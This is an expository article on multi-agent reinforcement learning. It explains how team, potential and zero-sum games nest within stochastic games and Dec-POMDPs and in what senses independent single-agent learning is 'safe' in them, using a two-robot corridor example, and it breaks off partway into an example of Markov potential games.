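# How team, potential and zero-sum games nest inside stochastic games and Dec-POMDPs, and when single-agent reinforcement learning is safe in them

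## The models: one agent, many agents, and what each can see

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Most of the theory describes one agent alone in its surroundings, but many tasks involve several agents, such as cars at an intersection, robots in a warehouse or players at a poker table. Researchers classify these problems by how the agents' rewards relate to one another and by how much each agent observes.

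Sorting games into classes is useful in practice because, in a benign class, an engineer might give every agent an ordinary single-agent algorithm and let each treat the others as part of the environment. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, write that where agents share an objective, single-agent algorithms "can be applied safely". Whether that is true depends on the class of game and on what "safely" means.

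### One agent

Two delivery robots, East and West, stand at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. Each has a parcel to carry to the far side, and at every step each robot either goes or waits. If one goes while the other waits, the first delivers its parcel and the other then has the corridor to itself. If both go, they jam, lose 5 points each and return to their starting points. If both wait, nothing happens. Delivering an urgent parcel earns 20 points and delivering an ordinary one earns 10. Each parcel is independently urgent with probability one half. These numbers are arbitrary.

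To begin with, only East learns. West follows a fixed routine and goes with probability 1/10 at each step. East then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next and a reward. Formally it is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state here records the two parcel labels and which robots have yet to cross.
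- A is the set of actions, go and wait.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

The tuple doesn't include West, whose coin flips are part of P. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) notes that the agent therefore doesn't need past interactions. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) suggests reading γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. With γ = 0.9, the value used from here on, 20 points one step from now are worth 18 today.

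A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward it earns on average from a given state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Suppose East's parcel is urgent and its policy is always to go. Nine times in ten it delivers and earns 20. One time in ten it jams, loses 5 and faces the same state a step later. The policy's value V therefore satisfies V = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.9V), which gives about 19.2. Waiting until West has gone is worth about 9.5, so going is optimal. East has no reason to randomise, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time.

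East need not know P or R to find that policy. In Q-learning, the standard example of a single-agent algorithm, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for each action in each state, and after each step nudges the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also needs P and R to stay put, a condition that costs nothing while West keeps to its routine.

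An MDP becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, when the agent cannot see the whole state. Suppose West has two routines, a slow one in which it goes one time in ten and a brisk one in which it goes one time in two, and a coin toss each morning picks between them without East seeing the result. The tuple grows to ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩, where Ω is a set of observations and O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The routine is part of the state but not of the observation, so East has to infer it. East does better by going when West follows the slow routine and waiting when West follows the brisk one. If West holds back on the first step, the probability of the slow routine rises from 50% to 64%. East's probabilities for the two routines form a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Treating beliefs as states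 can turn a POMDP back into a fully observed MDP, though a much larger one.

### Several agents, and how their rewards relate

If West also chooses its actions, the model becomes a stochastic game, ⟨N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ⟩. This extends the MDP with a number of agents N and, for each agent i, an action set Aⁱ and a reward function Rⁱ. All agents see the state and act simultaneously, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action. When N = 1, the game is an MDP.

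Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests, in a version where play has some chance of ending at every step. Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it to machine learning four decades after Shapley, under its other name, Markov game. Many papers now credit Littman with inventing it, an error that UoE Agents' *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* sets out to correct.

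The same blog post makes a more consequential point about what counts as a solution. In an MDP, "maximise your expected return" is a complete instruction. In a stochastic game it is not, because East's return depends on West's policy, and until somebody specifies that policy nobody can tell whether East has succeeded. Game theory fills the gap in two steps. A best response for agent i is a policy that earns i the most against given policies π₋ᵢ of all the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies π* in which every agent plays a best response to the rest:

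Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ

Authors usually require this in every state, not only the initial one. Fink proved in 1964 that such an equilibrium exists in every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states, actions and players. *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL* (Barakat, 2025) sketches a proof. But a game may have several equilibria, which causes many problems.

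Suppose that one morning East's parcel is urgent, West's is ordinary, and both robots can read both labels. Only the rewards will change.

Suppose first that each robot keeps its own points. If East goes first, East earns 20 and West, a step later, earns 9 after discounting. If West goes first, East earns 18 and West 10. Both orders are equilibria, because the robot that waits would cause a jam by going and the robot that goes would lose time by waiting. In a third equilibrium, both robots randomise. Each robot earns more by going first, so the game has mixed motives. Yang and Wang use nearly the same case, two cars that each yield or rush at an intersection.

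Suppose instead that both robots receive the sum of the points, which makes this a team game. East first is now worth 29 to each of them, and West first is worth 28. The robots no longer disagree about who should go first, but they still have to coordinate, because West first is still an equilibrium. East can't improve that outcome by going alone, and West can't improve it by waiting alone, so they would have to switch together.

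In the final case, the robots belong to rival firms, and each scores its own points minus the other's, so the rewards sum to zero. East comes out ahead by 11 if it goes first and by 8 if West does. West benefits from delay, because discounting shrinks its loss, and the robots are delayed whenever both do the same thing. Any fixed choice by East therefore fails, because West can copy it. In equilibrium, East goes with probability about 0.2 and West with probability about 0.8, and the game is worth roughly 7.8 points to East. East has to randomize here, whereas in an MDP a deterministic policy always suffices. Littman illustrates the need to randomize with rock, paper, scissors.

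### What each agent sees

If the rewards stay the same but each robot can read only its own parcel's label, the model is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). A POSG is a tuple ⟨N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ, {Ωⁱ}, O⟩, which adds to the stochastic game a set of observations Ωⁱ for each agent and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) gives an exact algorithm for POSGs that last a fixed number of steps.

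If all agents also have the same reward function, R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ, the POSG is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000; journal version 2002) defined the model and showed that solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is far harder in the worst case than solving an MDP. One of its motivating cases is a pair of robots pushing a box, where talking takes time they could spend pushing.

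When both robots in the corridor team see both labels, their best plan sends an urgent parcel ahead of an ordinary one and earns 28.75 points on average. When each sees only its own label, their best plan is to fix an order in advance, such as East always first, which earns 28.5. That plan does worse only on the one morning in four when East's parcel is ordinary and West's is urgent. A rule such as "go only if your parcel is urgent" earns less than a fixed order, because two urgent parcels cause a jam and two ordinary ones cause an idle step. Randomising does not help either, because every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*.

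The belief state used to solve a POMDP is no longer available in the same form, because East and West have different evidence and so share no common belief to plan from. Each must also account for what the other will do. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in a symposium version of the POSG paper, identify this as the central difficulty. They extend each agent's belief to cover the other agents' future plans as well as the state.

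Definitions of a policy differ on whether the agent can use its past observations, which can matter in practice. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman define a policy as a map from an agent's whole observation history to an action, whereas Yang and Wang's POSG policy maps only the current observation to an action. A robot with the second kind of policy could not use the fact that its partner held back a moment ago.

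Rewards and observations vary independently, so the corridor yields six problems:

| Rewards | Both robots read both labels | Each robot reads only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Team game | Dec-POMDP |
| Individual | Mixed-motive stochastic game | Mixed-motive POSG |
| Opposed | Zero-sum stochastic game | Zero-sum POSG |

Potential games, in which one function tracks every agent's incentives even though their rewards differ, need a finer division of the rows.

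### Learning alone and training together

In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning and treats the others as part of its environment. In Barakat's description of the protocol for stochastic games, an agent observes the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the others' actions or policies. With partial views, it has only its own observation in place of the state. Independent learning needs no central computer or sharing of private data, and it scales well. In a given state, ten robots with five actions each have 50 individual actions to track, compared with nearly ten million joint actions.

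The difficulty is that the other agents are learning too. In the version where each robot keeps its own points, East's policy of always going was worth 19.2 when West went one time in ten. If West learns to go one time in two, East's policy is worth only 13.6, and waiting becomes the best response, worth 16.4. The corridor, the rewards and East's policy have not changed, but East's estimates are out of date because they are based on West's earlier behavior.

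The field calls this non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) also call it the moving target problem in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. The rules of the game stay fixed, but the MDP that a single learner faces changes because its P and R depend on the others' policies. If those policies are fixed, the MDP is fixed too, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, and single-agent theory applies again. If they change, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) judge in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the basic framework of most single-agent analysis no longer holds.

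Q-learning can still work without a proof, however. Littman trained two Q-learners against each other on a small grid version of soccer, though he conceded that the procedure was "not mathematically justified". One resulting policy won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one.

A common alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution. While the agents learn, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state, the other agents' policies or an estimate of the joint value. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark built on the video game, defines this setting as one where training can use every agent's history and the global state, but each learned policy can depend only on its own agent's history.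 Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to the planning work that produced the Dec-POMDP.

For the corridor team, a trainer that reads both labels could permanently settle the order of crossing. It could not raise the average above 28.5, because East still cannot read West's label on the warehouse floor. The method also requires someone with the authority to train both robots, which rival firms would be unlikely to grant.

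### Four senses of "safe"

Yang and Wang argue that single-agent learning is safe when agents share an objective, because each can choose the action that maximises its own reward. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, argue that members of robot teams with partial views "cannot simply apply single-agent solution techniques in parallel". Some of this disagreement is about what the agents can observe. The rest is hard to judge without defining a safe outcome. There are at least four possible definitions, and a class of games can satisfy one but fail another.

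1. Does learning settle down? Two robots that jam too often may both learn to wait, find that waiting earns nothing, start going again, and jam. Nothing in the definition of independent learning rules out their circling like this indefinitely.

2. Does it settle at an equilibrium? After enough jams both robots might wait for good, having stopped exploring. Play is then perfectly stable, but either robot would gain by going. Littman warns that pairs of Q-learners are prone to "locking up" in roughly this fashion, with both ceasing to learn too early.

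3. Is the equilibrium a good one? A team that settles on West first earns 28 points when it could have had 29. The gap is a single point here, but nothing in the definition of equilibrium keeps it small.

4. Does the policy still work with partners or opponents it did not train with? Take East from a pair that learned East first, and West from a pair that learned West first. Each plays its half of an equilibrium. Together they jam at every step, for a shared return of −100. With opponents the danger is exploitation, and Littman's soccer players are an early case. Littman froze each trained policy and then trained a challenger specifically to beat it. The Q-learned policies, including the one that had beaten the hand-built player, did not win a single game. A policy trained in self-play with minimax-Q, Littman's variant that plans for the worst-case opponent, won 37.5%. Littman's explanation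 is that Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

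## Which class contains which: proofs from the definitions

If one class of games contains another, any guarantee for the larger class also holds for the smaller one, and any counterexample in the smaller class is also a counterexample for the larger one. The nesting therefore helps us determine when single-agent reinforcement learning is safe without running an algorithm.

Yang and Wang draw the nesting as a diagram inside the class of POSGs. In the upper half every agent sees the state, and in the lower half all agents share a reward. With ⊂ for "lies inside", the two halves run:

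- MDP ⊂ team games ⊂ potential games ⊂ identical-interest games ⊂ stochastic games
- MDP ⊂ team games ⊂ Dec-MDPs ⊂ Dec-POMDPs

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP whose agents could work out the state by pooling their observations. Team games appear in both chains because they are the overlap of stochastic games and Dec-POMDPs. Yang and Wang also put zero-sum games inside stochastic games, but their caption doesn't relate zero-sum games to potential games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states as a proposition the inclusions that don't involve potential games, and adds that neither stochastic games nor Dec-POMDPs contain the other.

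Yang and Wang make their safety claim for the identical-interest class, the second largest in the upper chain. They base it on each agent maximising its own reward and give no theorem for it at that point.

In a team game from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive K if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and lose P if they differ, where K and P are positive. The team optimum is for both to choose 1. This is also an equilibrium, as every team optimum must be, because a switch that helped one agent would raise the shared reward above its maximum. But both choosing 0 is an equilibrium too, since an agent that switches alone loses P. K can be arbitrarily large, so an equilibrium of a team game can fall short of the optimum by any amount. Every class in the two chains except the MDP contains this game, so reaching an equilibrium in those classes does not guarantee reaching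 a good one.

### What "identical interest" means

Most authors use "identical-interest game" as another name for a team game. With that meaning, identical-interest games are a subset of potential games, and Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) classify them that way in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call team games common interest games, Garrido-Merchán calls them common-payoff games, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists "partnership games" as another name.

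In a footnote, Yang and Wang knowingly depart from the usual meaning of "identical-interest games". They use the term for games with an objective that all agents collectively optimise, although individual rewards may differ. The class includes team games, potential games and "team-average" games, in which the objective is the average of the agents' rewards.

Team-average games make the class hard to define, because any stochastic game becomes one once somebody tells the agents to maximise the average of their rewards. Membership then depends on that instruction and not on the rewards. The safety argument also fails here, because an agent that maximises its own reward can lower the average. When each robot in the corridor keeps its own points, West earns 10 by going first and only 9 by going second, but West going first cuts the total from 29 to 28.

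*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) uses "common interest" in yet another sense. In its games the agents may have different costs, but there is a set of joint policies that every agent strictly prefers to all the rest. The agents therefore agree on which joint policies are best but may rank the others differently. Every team game satisfies this definition, but some potential games do not, as the prisoner's dilemma will show.

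### Every team game is a potential game

The remaining relations in the upper chain are easiest to prove for one-round games, which have a single state and end after one joint action. A game with several states can have a potential for immediate rewards without having one for long-run values, or the reverse.

Write uᵢ(a) for agent i's payoff from the joint action a. A one-round game is a potential game if a single function Φ of the joint action satisfies

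uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

whenever one agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ and the others keep playing a₋ᵢ. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1996. In a team game every agent has the same payoff u, so Φ = u satisfies the equation immediately. Every team game is therefore a potential game.

With finitely many actions, some joint action maximises Φ. From there, no player can raise Φ by changing only their own action, so no player can raise their own payoff that way either. The joint action is therefore an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

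Potential games differ from team games in only one respect. Subtract Φ from agent i's payoff. By the equation above, what is left does not change when i changes its action, so it depends only on the others:

uᵢ(a) = Φ(a) + gᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

In a potential game, each agent's payoff is thus the shared payoff of a team game plus a term that the agent cannot influence. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) credits this form to Ui (2000), and Hwang and Rey-Bellet use it as their definition. The extra term is usually called "nonstrategic" because it never affects which action is best for the agent that receives it.

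Some engineers add such a term on purpose. A difference reward gives an agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received had that agent taken some default action. The amount subtracted does not depend on the agent's actual action. Garrido-Merchán proves that the resulting game is a potential game whose potential is the original team reward, and that it has the same pure equilibria as the original team game.

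### Testing for a potential

Monderer and Shapley also found a way to check for an exact potential without guessing Φ. If two agents take turns switching between two actions each, while everyone else's actions stay fixed, they are back where they started after four switches. Each switch changes the payoff of the agent that made it. The game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes sum to zero around every such cycle.

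If a potential Φ exists, the switchers' gains around a closed loop sum to zero, because their sum is the total change in Φ. For the converse with two agents, we set Φ to zero at some starting joint action. We reach any other joint action by switching one agent's action at a time, and define Φ there as the sum of the switchers' gains. Because these loop sums are zero, every route gives the same total, so Φ is well defined and its changes match each agent's gains.

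The corridor makes a convenient test case if the robots decide only once. Take the morning when East's parcel is urgent and West's is ordinary. If exactly one robot goes, both eventually deliver, for the totals given earlier. If both go they jam, lose 5 points each and stop for the day. If both wait, neither earns anything. Starting with both waiting, the switcher's payoff changes as follows:

| Step | Shared points | Own points | Rival firms |
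|---|---|---|---|
| East decides to go | +29 | +20 | +11 |
| West decides to go as well | −39 | −14 | +11 |
| East goes back to waiting | +38 | +23 | +8 |
| West goes back to waiting | −28 | −10 | +8 |
| Sum | 0 | 19 | 38 |

The team version passes, as it must. The own-points version fails, so it has no exact potential, but it does have a weighted potential. This looser definition only requires the potential to match each agent's payoff changes after dividing them by a positive constant specific to that agent. East's changes sum to 43 and West's to −24, so dividing East's by 43 and West's by 24 makes the loop sum to zero.

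An ordinal potential is looser still, because its change need only have the same sign as the change in the switching agent's payoff. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, an ordinal potential rises at every step. In a finite game it cannot rise forever, so the agents stop at a pure equilibrium.

When the robots belong to rival firms, each step of the loop raises the payoff of the robot that takes it. No function can rise at every step of a closed loop, so this version does not have even an ordinal potential. If the robots kept taking turns to improve their own payoffs, they would go around the loop indefinitely.

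### A potential aligns incentives, not welfare

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The game is the standard example of individual incentives leading to a bad collective result, and it has an exact potential:

| Joint action | Payoffs | Potential Φ | Total payoff |
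|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 against a cooperator, as Φ rises from 0 to 2, and gains 1 against a defector, as Φ rises from 2 to 3. The potential is highest at mutual defection, and outcomes with higher potential have lower total payoffs.

Subtracting Φ from a player's payoff shows why. The remainder, called the nonstrategic term, is 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 if the other player defects. Φ leaves this term out because players cannot affect it by changing their own action. When the other player switches from defecting to cooperating, Φ falls by 1 or 2 points, but the nonstrategic term rises by 5, so the player's payoff rises by at least 3. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that nonstrategic terms have no effect on where the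 equilibria are but largely determine how good they are. Changing these terms alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

This is a serious problem for Yang and Wang's safety claim, which explicitly covers potential games. A player who follows their advice and maximises its own reward will defect, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have had 3. This failure is worse than the one in the corridor team. The robots there might settle on West first, but East first is also an equilibrium and they could in principle find it. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so a better way of choosing among equilibria would not help.

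The prisoner's dilemma is also outside Yongacoglu and colleagues' common interest class. Each player's favourite outcome is to be the only defector, so there is no set of outcomes that both prefer to all the rest.

### Where zero-sum and potential games overlap

Let v(a, b) be the first player's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, so that the second player receives −v(a, b). Around the cycle from (a, b) to (a′, b), (a′, b′), (a, b′) and back, the switchers' payoff changes sum to

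2[v(a′, b) − v(a, b) − v(a′, b′) + v(a, b′)]

For an exact potential this must be zero, so v(a′, b) − v(a, b) = v(a′, b′) − v(a, b′). The first player's gain from switching from a to a′ must be the same whatever the second player does. This holds for all actions only if v is a sum of one term for each player's action, v(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). Conversely, any payoff of that form has the potential f(a) − g(b). *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) attributes the result to Brânzei, Mallozzi and Tijs (2003).

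So the overlap exists, but the games in it involve no strategic interaction. The first player picks the action with the highest f and the second picks the one with the lowest g, each without needing to know anything about the other. This makes single-agent learning easy. Rock, paper, scissors is outside the overlap, and so is matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

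Matching pennies also shows that a common interest game in Yongacoglu and colleagues' sense need not be a potential game. Suppose each player has a third action that pays both players 10 if both choose it and nothing if only one does. Both players then strictly prefer the outcome where both choose it to every other outcome. But the deviating players' payoff changes around the cycle of the original four outcomes still don't sum to zero, so the game has no exact potential. Neither common interest games nor potential games contain the other class, and team games belong to both.

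The overlap grows if a game needs only the same incentives as a zero-sum game, ignoring nonstrategic terms. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) gives a test for this, which a game passes if reversing the sign of one player's payoffs produces a potential game. The prisoner's dilemma above fails, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If the lone defector's payoff is 4 instead of 5, defecting gains exactly 1 in both cases and the game passes. It then has the incentives of both a team game and a zero-sum game, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that two-player games with both kinds of incentives generically have a strictly dominant action for each player, as this one does.

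The zero-sum condition places almost no restriction on games with three or more players. Any game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's, and the original players' incentives don't change. A prisoner's dilemma with a bank that funds the payoffs is therefore a three-player zero-sum game, and so is the corridor team with a customer who pays for the deliveries. Both have exact potentials, since the bystander never switches actions, but neither has the separable form that a two-player zero-sum game needs to have one.

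The third player need not be idle. Hwang and Rey-Bellet analyse firms that each choose how much to produce, with a price that falls in proportion to total output. With three firms, the game has the incentives of both a team game and a zero-sum game. Any two firms hurt each other by producing more, but adding their combined loss to the third firm's payoff cancels it in the total. This doesn't affect anyone's choices, because the third firm controls neither output. Guarantees for zero-sum games therefore usually specify two players, and they no longer apply without that condition.

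### Splitting a game into alignment and conflict

Every two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game, though most are neither. Let A be the first player's payoff matrix and B the second's. In the team game, both players receive (A + B)/2. In the zero-sum game, the first player receives (A − B)/2 and the second receives (B − A)/2. Adding the two games gives the first player A and the second B. Hwang and Rey-Bellet credit this split to Kalai and Kalai (2010).

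In the corridor, the own-points game is half the team game plus half the game between rival firms, so its cycle sum of 19 is the average of 0 and 38. The team part of any game adds nothing to a cycle sum, so the whole sum comes from the zero-sum part. A two-player game therefore has an exact potential if and only if its zero-sum part is separable. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because, in its zero-sum part, each player gains 2.5 points for defecting and loses 2.5 if the other defects. The net effect is to transfer 2.5 points from a lone cooperator to a lone defector, and zero otherwise.

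The split into A + B and A − B therefore overstates the conflict, because some of the zero-sum part may be harmless. Candogan and colleagues separate the two more carefully. They picture a game as a network in which each joint action is a point, and a line connects any two points that differ in one player's action. Along each line runs a flow equal to the gain of the player who switches. A standard theorem about flows on networks, the Helmholtz decomposition, then divides the game uniquely into three parts:

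- The potential part has a flow that comes from differences in a single function Φ, like water running between fixed heights.
- The harmonic part has a flow that circulates, with as much entering each point as leaving it.
- The nonstrategic part has no flow at all, because it consists of payoffs that the recipient cannot influence.

Potential games are exactly the games with no harmonic part. Candogan and colleagues call a game with no potential part a harmonic game. Examples include matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

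The one-round corridor has four joint actions, arranged in a square. In the own-points version, the flow around the square adds up to 19, so the harmonic part is an even circulation of 19/4 = 4.75 per step. Removing it leaves gains of 15.25, −18.75, 18.25 and −14.75, which sum to zero. These are the differences of a potential function that equals 0 when both robots wait, 15.25 when East goes first, −3.5 when they jam and 14.75 when West goes first. In the nearest potential game, the two orders of crossing are still the equilibria, and East going first has the slightly higher potential.

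When two players have the same number of actions and the nonstrategic part has been removed, the harmonic part is (A − B)/2 minus its separable component. That component belongs to the potential part, so a zero-sum game can have a potential part too. The game between rival firms has one, because its gains of 11, 11, 8 and 8 consist of a circulation of 9.5 plus a remainder. Rock, paper, scissors also has one when the three kinds of win have different payoffs.

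Only some harmonic games are zero-sum, although Yang and Wang describe them as a general class of zero-sum games. Candogan and colleagues prove that harmonic payoffs sum to zero when all players have the same number of actions and the game has no nonstrategic part. Otherwise they may not. In one of their examples, a player with two actions faces a player with three, and whenever the first wins 3 the second loses 2. In every harmonic game, uniform randomisation by all players is an equilibrium, and, except in special cases, no pure equilibrium exists. These results do not establish how learning behaves in these games.

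A game with randomly drawn payoffs will almost never have an exact potential. A game between two players with ten actions each has 200 payoffs, so the space of such games has 200 dimensions. By Candogan and colleagues' formulas, the potential part accounts for 99 of these, the harmonic part for 81 and the nonstrategic part for 20. A game has an exact potential only if its harmonic part is zero in all 81 dimensions. With more players, the harmonic part grows relative to the potential part. For ten players with two actions each, the harmonic part has 4,097 dimensions and the potential part has 1,023.

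An equilibrium of a potential game is an approximate equilibrium of any game close to it. If two games' payoffs differ by at most ε everywhere, no player in one game can gain more than 2ε by deviating from an equilibrium of the other. The own-points corridor differs from its nearest potential game by at most 2.375, so neither robot in the corridor could gain more than 4.75 by deviating from an equilibrium of that potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on the same decomposition to score games by how close they are to having a potential, with harmonic games at zero.

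### What the agents observe

All the classes in Yang and Wang's lower chain have a shared reward, so they differ only in what the agents observe. A team game can be written as a Dec-POMDP by keeping its rewards, actions and transitions. Every agent's observation set is the set of states S, and the observation function O gives every agent the true state with probability 1. A Dec-POMDP policy may also use past observations, but they don't help the team here, because a planner choosing joint actions would face an MDP, where the current state is enough to act optimally.

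A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' joint observation always identifies the state. Formally, there is a function φ from joint observations to states such that P(sₜ = φ(oₜ)) = 1 at every step. Team games satisfy this condition because each agent's own observation identifies the state.

The corridor team with private labels is a Dec-MDP because each robot observes its own label and whether it has crossed, and the two robots' observations together determine the state. The robots do not share these observations, so neither observes the full state, and the problem is therefore not a team game.

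Garrido-Merchán gives an example outside the Dec-MDP class. Two rescuers must decide which of two doors hides a victim, and each receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. Even if both signals point left, the probability that the victim is behind the left door is only about 94%, so pooling the signals does not reveal the state. Garrido-Merchán notes that perfect sensors would turn the problem into a Dec-MDP. They would even turn it into a team game, because each rescuer alone would know which door hides the victim.

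Single-agent problems are the case N = 1. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP. Its joint observation is that agent's observation, so a POMDP is a Dec-MDP only if the agent can identify the state from its current observation, in which case the POMDP is an MDP.

These examples also show that neither stochastic games nor Dec-POMDPs contain the other class. The corridor with rival firms and visible labels is a stochastic game, but its rewards differ, so it is not a Dec-POMDP. The rescuers' problem is a Dec-POMDP, but neither rescuer sees the state, so it is not a stochastic game. A game that belongs to both classes has a shared reward and a visible state, which is the definition of a team game.

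A theorem about potential games in Yang and Wang's sense therefore covers team games and no other Dec-POMDPs. One can still apply it to any Dec-POMDP by treating each agent's complete policy as a single action chosen before play begins, which makes the Dec-POMDP a one-round team game and so a potential game. But an agent with two actions and two possible observations must then choose among more than two billion deterministic policies, even in a five-step task.

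## What changes when the game has states

In a game with several states, an action earns an immediate reward and helps determine the next state, which affects everyone's later rewards. A potential can therefore track either immediate rewards or long-run values, and authors use the term "potential game" for both.

### Two definitions

A stochastic game is a per-state potential game if some function φ satisfies

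Rⁱ(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rⁱ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − φ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

in every state s, whenever one agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ. This is the one-round condition applied to each state's immediate rewards. It places no restriction on the transitions.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, use long-run values instead. Write Vᵢ(s; π) for agent i's value from state s under the joint policy π. A Markov potential game has a function Φ such that

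Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every starting state and all policies that depend only on the current state. In effect, each agent's whole policy becomes a single action in a one-round game, and that game must have an exact potential from every starting state. As in the one-round case, each value splits into a shared part and a part that the agent cannot influence:

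Vᵢ(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ)

The value-based definition matters more for learning, because a reinforcement learner tries to raise its value, not just its next reward. Leonardos and colleagues assume this definition in their convergence theorem for independent learners. They note that a few other papers use the name "Markov potential game" mainly for per-state potential games with extra conditions, so readers can't tell from the name alone which definition a theorem assumes.

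The value-based definition is also much harder to check. The four-switch cycle test for immediate rewards covers pairs of actions in each state, but the test for values must cover pairs of policies, including randomised ones. An agent with five actions in each of ten states has nearly ten million deterministic policies.

Team games meet both definitions. Agents with the same reward also have the same value, which serves as the potential. The two definitions also coincide when there is only one state, because each agent's value is then its expected one-round payoff divided by 1 − γ. The prisoner's dilemma, repeated forever by players who ignore the past, is therefore a Markov potential game. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so policies that maximize a Markov potential need not maximize welfare.

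Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. To see why, take a joint policy that maximises the potential Φ, averaged over starting states. If all agents but one keep their policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Switching to that policy cannot lower the agent's value, and so cannot lower Φ, so Φ stays at its maximum. Repeating this for each agent gives a deterministic joint policy that still maximises Φ, and no agent can gain by leaving it.

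Since the definition compares whole policies, it does not require an agent's objective to be a sum of rewards. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends it to objectives that depend on an agent's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Examples include exploring as evenly as possible and imitating an expert. Markov potential games are a special case of this larger class. In some of the new games, all agents have the same objective, such as a patrol team that wants its combined visits to match a target distribution. These are not team games in the usual sense, because no per-step reward adds up to the shared objective.

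### Fighting over the next state

Leonardos and colleagues give three examples that separate the two definitions. In the first, agents A and B move between two states. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing, whatever they do. In state 1, B receives 2 and A receives nothing. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when their choices differ.

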